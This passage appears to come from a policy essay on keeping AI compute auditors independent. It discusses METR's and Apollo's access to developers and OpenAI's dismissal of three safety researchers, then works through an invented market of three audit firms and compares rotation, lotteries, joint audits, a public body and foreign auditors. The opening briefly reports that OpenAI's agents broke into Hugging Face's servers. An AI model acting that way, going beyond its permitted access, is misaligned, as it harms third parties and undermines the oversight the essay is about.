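METR has continued to assess Anthropic, and in November it published a report on the company's use of AI to speed up model development. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the top companies are to letting AI build more powerful models on its own. OpenAI also chose METR as an embedded assessor, less than three months after METR's detailed report on OpenAI's agents breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

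The OpenAI case shows that a developer may invite back an evaluator that has reported on its failures, but METR is unusually well known. Dropping METR after a harsh review would probably make the news, whereas a small, new audit firm could lose its access without anyone noticing. Some of the later work may also have been under way before the earlier reports appeared. Outsiders also cannot tell what an evaluator chose to leave out of its reports.

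### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees, who know which records exist and what those records leave out. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about contact with METR.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers and accused them of a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

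The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly about safety. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

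The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. A developer has to be able to punish real leaks, and an employee can break confidentiality rules while helping an evaluator. But even without knowing what happened, many other employees will avoid talking to evaluators if they can't tell which conversations are safe.

The terms of OpenAI's November pilot are clearer, but they restrict the assessors. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

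In a compute audit, rules like these could keep auditors from getting the most useful evidence. An engineer who knew that the logging system lost records from the hours before each crash could quickly explain the problem to an auditor. Under Apollo's terms, an engineer not on the approved list couldn't do so without the company knowing. The Forum's September conditions call for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but they describe protection from retaliation only for the evaluators.

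## A worked example with six AI developers and three audit firms

This example uses invented companies and numbers. It applies safeguards from emissions verification and financial auditing to a market about as small as the one for compute auditing might be.

A country has six AI developers that need a compute audit every year, and three firms that can do the work: Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder audits developers 1 and 2, Birch audits 3 and 4, and Cedar audits 5 and 6. Every developer pays the same fee. Each firm has two lead auditors, who each direct one of its audits and act as independent reviewer for the other.

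### What a 15% fee limit would require

A firm needs at least seven equal clients to keep each one under 15% of its income. In the example, each client provides half of its firm's audit income. Even if one firm audited all six developers, it would get 16.7% of its income from each and break the limit.

A firm could meet the limit only by earning money elsewhere. For one fee to be 15% of its income, its total income must be 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7 fees. Two of those come from its audits, so it must earn about 4.7 more from other work. Together, the three firms would need other work worth 14 fees, more than twice what the developers pay for all their audits.

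Each firm would then earn 70% of its income outside compute auditing. Auditors of the EU's public-interest entities earn a similar share from other services, but the largest have thousands of staff. Alder has two lead auditors, and working for other clients leaves them less time for training logs.

Under the EU's milder test, all six developers would have to change firms after about five years. Their new firms would also have only two clients each, so they would all have to change again five years later. The test would in effect be a rotation rule, and every firm would remain as dependent on its clients as before. If audit fees were the firms' only income, the lowest limit they could all meet would be 50%.

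### Lead auditors who know a rival's secrets

Rotating people looks easier because Alder doesn't need to hire anyone. After five years, its two lead auditors swap clients, and neither returns to their former client for at least three years.

But each auditor has spent five years reading a developer's training logs. The logs show how many chips the developer gave to each model, how many large runs it abandoned and how much compute it used for reinforcement learning. A rival would find all of this useful. The auditor could give something away without handing over a document, because asking developer 2 why it still runs a certain kind of experiment might be enough of a hint.

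Companies also worry about leaks to rivals in financial auditing. *Proprietary information spillovers and supplier choice* finds that rivals are reluctant to hire the same auditor, and become less likely to share one when leaks would harm them more. *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners* (Kang, Lennox and Pandey, 2020) finds that these concerns make rivals avoid sharing an audit partner but not an audit office. Rivals seem to accept a shared firm as long as different people do the work. Alder's lead auditors end that separation when they swap clients.

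Some evidence supports the worry. *Do companies realize operational benefits from engaging a competitor's former auditor?* (Kleppe, 2025) found that companies improved their operating performance after hiring an auditor that a competitor had recently dismissed. The gains came from higher margins rather than higher sales. Kleppe thinks auditors may be sharing useful information, but the study didn't observe them doing so.

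Auditors may also pass useful knowledge between clients without leaking secrets. In *Do Shared Auditors Facilitate Follow-on Innovation?*, Tian, Yan and Zuo (2026) found that American companies that share a local audit office cite each other's patents 6.6% more often than comparable pairs do. Similar companies might choose the same auditor, so the researchers also looked at pairs that came to share an office because Arthur Andersen collapsed. Citations between those companies rose by 6.0%. Patents are public, so this isn't evidence that auditors leak secrets, but it suggests that what they learn at one client affects what they tell another. The effect was larger, at 8.6%, when both companies were innovation-intensive, as AI developers are.

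Suppose the developers' contracts forbid the swap. Moving to another firm doesn't help, because every lead auditor in the country has worked for a rival. The developers would also have to object to the independent reviews, since Alder's reviewer for developer 1 directs the audit of developer 2. Each developer would then need its own lead auditor and reviewer, or 12 people instead of six. When a lead auditor began the three-year break, the reviewer could take over, but a third person would have to review the work, so the same six fees would have to pay for 18 qualified people.

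The number falls back to 12 if the outgoing lead auditor may act as the reviewer during the break, which the European Commission tolerates at very small firms. The pattern of four years on and one year off, which European Accreditation accepted for factories, would work badly here because each lead auditor would spend one year in five reading a rival's logs and then return directly to the original client.

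Developers might agree to the swap if auditors saw less. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This keeps copies from leaving the building, but the lead auditor still remembers the information. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. That would protect secrets better, but a summary of the job log might leave out the hours the auditor is looking for.

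### How a developer runs out of firms

Suppose the law also copies California's limit of six years with one firm. In year seven, all six developers must change firms. If nobody has a conflict of interest, each developer can choose between the other two firms. Alder's clients could go to Birch, Birch's to Cedar and Cedar's to Alder, so every firm would still have two clients.

A few ordinary conflicts of interest change this. Birch built the systems that developers 1 and 2 use to log chip-hours. Alder wrote developer 5's method for counting failed runs. One of Cedar's lead auditors left a job at developer 1 eight months ago, and one of Alder's lead auditors owns shares in developer 6.

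| Developer | Firm at its six-year limit | Firm excluded for past advice | Firm excluded for shares or a recent job | Firms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | Birch | Cedar | None |
| 2 | Alder | Birch | – | Cedar |
| 3 | Birch | – | – | Alder, Cedar |
| 4 | Birch | – | – | Alder, Cedar |
| 5 | Cedar | Alder | – | Birch |
| 6 | Cedar | – | Alder | Birch |

Developer 1 has no lawful auditor, even though Cedar has room for another client. Developers 2, 5 and 6 have only one candidate each, so that firm can charge what it likes. Only developers 3 and 4 can choose between firms.

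A larger firm would solve Cedar's problem by sending someone else. Cedar has only two lead auditors and needs one to direct the audit and the other to review it, so one person's conflict excludes the whole firm. EU law allows Cedar to hire an outside reviewer, but the other qualified people all work for Alder or Birch.

If each of the three rules excludes at most one firm, a developer needs four firms to be sure that at least one is eligible, and five to be sure that at least two are.

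The result in the table isn't unlikely. Suppose each firm has an independent one-in-three chance of a conflict with any developer it doesn't currently audit. Each developer then has a one-in-nine chance of having no other firm to switch to. The chance that at least one of the six developers is in this position is 1 − (8/9)^6, or about 51%. Real conflicts wouldn't be independent, since a developer that buys a lot of advice may well buy it from several firms.

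Some of the conflicts are temporary. Cedar's lead auditor left developer 1 eight months ago, so a 12-month cooling-off period has four months to run. Alder's lead auditor can sell the shares in developer 6, if there is a buyer. Birch's conflict lasts as long as developers 1 and 2 use its logging systems. A law could therefore let Alder audit developer 1 for a seventh year, provided that Cedar takes over when its conflict ends. If the law rotated only the lead auditor, as the EU does, Alder could keep auditing developer 1 without an exception.

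### Removing a firm

Suppose instead that in year four the regulator finds that Alder approved figures it knew to be false, and withdraws Alder's licence. Birch and Cedar now have to audit all six developers. Each audit needs a lead auditor and a reviewer, so there are 12 jobs. With four people to do them instead of six, each person's workload rises by half, from two jobs to three.

Birch and Cedar could hire Alder's lead auditors, which would restore the number of qualified people but leave those who approved the false figures auditing again for a different firm. To prevent this, the regulator would have to bar them individually and accept the shortage.

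If Alder lost its licence, developer 1 would immediately struggle to find an impartial auditor. Birch built developer 1's log, and Cedar would also have a conflict if its lead auditor had already moved there from developer 1. The other firms' conflicts therefore protect Alder from losing its licence.

The Big Four have similar protection. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned in 2008 that losing another large firm could weaken competition on fees. With only two firms left in the example, both overworked, the developers would have little power to bargain over fees.

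### Drawing the auditor by lot

Random assignment, which was part of the Gujarat reform, would stop developers from picking a lenient firm. But with only three firms, a developer would have a one in three chance of getting the same firm the next year. If a conflict of interest ruled out one firm, the chance would be one in two, and if conflicts ruled out two, the developer would always get the same firm. With 34 equally likely firms, the number that took part in Gujarat in 2010, the chance of a repeat would be about 3%.

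Repeat visits do less harm under a lottery, because pleasing the developer doesn't improve a firm's chance of coming back. A developer could still reward a lenient firm with a consulting contract, and would have good reason to, because the chance that the firm will audit it again at least once in the next five years is 1 − (2/3)^5, or 87%.

A yearly draw would also spread trade secrets faster than any other rule. After five draws, each firm would on average have read the logs of 5.2 of the six developers, compared with two if it had kept its clients. Assigning auditors for three years at a time would slow this and give them more time to learn each developer's systems.

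### Approvals, second reviewers and back-checks

Other safeguards add checks instead of removing auditors.

The regulator could approve each firm's conflict-of-interest plan, as California does for emissions verifiers. Three firms and six developers make only 18 possible pairings, so a small office could examine all of them every year. For developer 1, Cedar might propose to keep its conflicted lead auditor off the audit and bring in a university computing expert as reviewer. If the regulator agreed, developer 1 would have an auditor again. The drawback is that rejecting the plan would leave developer 1 without an auditor, and Cedar knows this. Publishing each plan, with the reasons for accepting it, would make it harder for the regulator to approve a bad one without anyone noticing. The regulator would also need someone who understands training logs to judge the plans, and might have to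 hire them from one of the three firms.

Each audit could have a second reviewer from another firm that doesn't depend on the client. This would add six jobs to the existing 12, so each lead auditor would have three. They would also have three each after the loss of a firm, but reviewing takes less time than directing an audit. If Alder and Birch reviewed each other's work, both would have a reason to be lenient. The firms could instead work in a ring, with Alder reviewing Birch, Birch reviewing Cedar and Cedar reviewing Alder. But each outside reviewer would still see the logs of a developer whose rivals they audit, and developers that object to Alder's swap would probably object to this too.

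Back-checks don't take up any lead auditors' time if university or government computing centres do them. With six audits a year, the regulator could back-check every one. The earlier method of copying job records on 20 random days had about a 75% chance of exposing six missing days. If the same fault affected two runs, both back-checks would miss it only about 6% of the time. If each back-check cost a fifth of an audit fee, all six would cost 1.2 audit fees a year. Developers would have to let the back-checkers in during training, and the copied records would also need protection from theft.

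### Two firms on every audit

In a joint audit, two firms share the work and both sign the report. If all six developers had joint audits, each of the three firms would have four clients instead of two.

This makes the firms less dependent on each client. If the two firms split the fee equally, each client provides a quarter of a firm's audit income instead of half. To meet the 15% limit, a firm would need other income equal to about 1.3 full audit fees instead of 4.7.

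Joint audits also work well with firm rotation. If one of a developer's two firms leaves every three years and the third firm takes its place, Alder serves in years 1 to 6, Birch in years 4 to 9 and Cedar in years 7 to 12, and Alder returns in year 10. Every firm serves six years and then takes three off, as California requires. At each change, the firm that stays already knows the developer's systems.

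However, the arrangement needs all three firms to be free of conflicts, which in the table is true only for developers 3 and 4. Without firm rotation, developer 1 would have only Alder, but every other developer could still find two eligible firms.

*Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits* traces joint audits in France and Denmark to the 1930s. They were meant to make auditors more competent and independent. In the 1980s, large audit networks tried to get around the requirement. The main French association of auditors adopted one measure after another to stop them, and joint audits survived there. Denmark dropped the requirement in 2005. A compute law would need similar protection, because a second audit firm would add little if it had the same owner as the first.

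The evidence on quality is less encouraging. Economists compared data on listed Danish companies from 2002 to 2010, before and after the change. They found that joint audits came with higher fees but no significant difference in abnormal accruals, a rough sign of whether managers have adjusted their profits. But companies in France and Denmark already had many auditors to choose from. In the example, the main benefit of joint audits would be that no developer depended on a single firm.

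In Britain, Tyrie (2019), then chair of the competition authority, recommended compulsory joint audits in *Letter from Andrew Tyrie to Greg Clark* so that smaller firms would gain capacity and companies would have more choice. A weaker version, in which a small auditor would work alongside a Big Four firm, has "long since faded from discussion", according to Hinks in *Government reneges on audit reform*. When the government gave up its remaining audit reforms in January 2026, the minister responsible, McDougall (2026), wrote that some of them would raise costs for business and that major reform had become less urgent. An AI developer asked to pay two audit firms would very likely object to the cost as well.

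The arrangement would also greatly reduce secrecy. Each firm would see the logs of four developers every year, and after the first change of firms, some firms would have seen the logs of more than four.

### A public audit body

The government could instead employ the auditors itself. Developers couldn't choose or dismiss them, and no auditor would depend on a client's fee.

A single body would also make better use of a few people. Of the six lead auditors in the example, both of Alder's have worked on developer 1 for six years, and one of Cedar's used to work for that developer. If only one of Birch's helped to build the log, that leaves one person from Birch and one from Cedar. They could direct and review the audit if they worked for the same public body, but while they work for separate firms, the bans on those firms exclude them. The person from Birch might still hesitate to find fault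 with a former employer's software, so the person from Cedar should probably direct the audit.

The nearest precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. They work at the plant full time and live nearby, so they could easily grow too close to the people they inspect. From 1997 to September 2025, the NRC limited each posting to seven years, according to its inspector general (NRC OIG 2025).

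The NRC has long had to weigh that limit against a shortage of inspectors. The NRC (1997) noted that its resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past, and that turnover among them had risen in each of the previous four years. In September 2025, the commissioners raised the limit to ten years because of "continued difficulty" in filling the posts (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson 2025) explains that the old limit made inspectors move home at least every seven years. The NRC also opened the job to people with degrees in physical sciences as well as engineering, without lowering its training requirements.

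In 2024 the NRC introduced exceptions to its seven-year limit while another part of its guidance still applied the limit to everyone. The NRC's inspector general found that this inconsistency could undermine confidence in the regulator and create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC responded by removing the stricter version. A compute regulator that expects to need exceptions should write them into the rule from the start.

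NRC staff argued that other measures would reveal any loss of objectivity during a longer posting. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* lists several safeguards that don't require a replacement inspector. Resident inspectors must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. A manager should watch each of them at work at least once a year, and must record in the annual performance review whether the inspector is still objective. Among other things, managers ask whether the inspector independently checks what the company says. The NRC also looks for hostility towards the plant, which the familiarity rules for emissions verifiers don't cover.

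These checks depend on the agency having money and staff. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reported a red rating, the worst, on whether resident inspectors were gaining experience at other sites. Aird blamed the government shutdown in late 2025 and expected the rating to recover in 2026. Seven inspectors' offices were also less than 90% staffed, although staffing had improved. An audit firm with paying clients would have kept working through the shutdown.

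Placing two resident auditors at each of the six developers would take 12 qualified people, and the example has only six. A smaller body could visit only during large training runs. Six lead auditors in one organisation could still each spend a week at another developer, following the NRC's practice. Each developer would then be checked by someone new, who would learn much less about it than an auditor who had worked with its logs for five years. But many of the auditors would earn more at a developer, and public employment alone would not stop them from hoping for a job there.

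Political pressure would be a bigger danger for a public body than for a private firm. According to ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, an order from President Trump required the NRC to revise its programme for overseeing reactors. NEI, the nuclear industry's trade body, welcomes the change. Its article *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* puts the total cut in direct inspection hours, including earlier reforms, at about 40%. The NRC says inspectors will spend more of their time on what matters most for safety, which may be true. But a public compute auditor could lose a similar share of its hours in the same way, and developers would have strong reason to lobby for such a cut.

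The NRC is also handing over the mock attacks on power plants that it has led since 1991 to test whether the guards can stop them. By 2028 the plants' operators will lead these drills while the NRC watches, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The equivalent in a compute audit would be to let the developer choose which days of its log to test.

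State secrecy is a harder problem. A government that buys AI models for its army might classify how much compute was used to train them, and its auditors might go easy on a supplier it needs. But secrecy doesn't have to keep inspectors out. Under NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), resident inspectors also work at Category 1 fuel facilities, which handle material that could be used in weapons, though the public can't check much of what they find. A compute auditor could at least publish whether a developer was above or below the legal threshold without giving the exact figure.

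### Auditors from abroad

Recognising foreign audit firms would enlarge the pool without training new auditors. Adding one foreign firm with no conflicts to the eligibility table would give developer 1 an auditor. If the foreign firm had the same one-in-three chance of a conflict with each developer as the other firms, the chance that at least one of the six developers had no eligible auditor would fall from 51% to about 20%. With two such foreign firms, it would fall to about 7%.

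Two countries with the same shortage could also help each other by sharing auditors. Suppose a neighbouring country also has six developers and three audit firms. If the countries keep their auditors separate, there is about a 76% chance that at least one of the 12 developers has no eligible replacement. If they share all six firms, the chance falls to about 5%. The number of auditors per developer is the same, but each developer has five possible replacements instead of two. These figures don't include the possibility that some of those firms are too busy to take the work.

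EU countries already accept each other's emissions verifiers, but training logs are more sensitive than gas bills. A government might refuse foreign auditors access to any developer with military contracts, for fear that a foreign state would order them to hand over what they had learned. If that ruled out three of the six developers, the foreign firms could audit only the other three, and developer 1 might not be among them.

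Governments could agree to let foreign auditors read the logs only on the developer's premises, a condition Illinois lets developers impose on any auditor. They could also limit recognition to auditors from allied countries. One advantage of foreign auditors over a public body is that the developer's own government would find it harder to pressure them.
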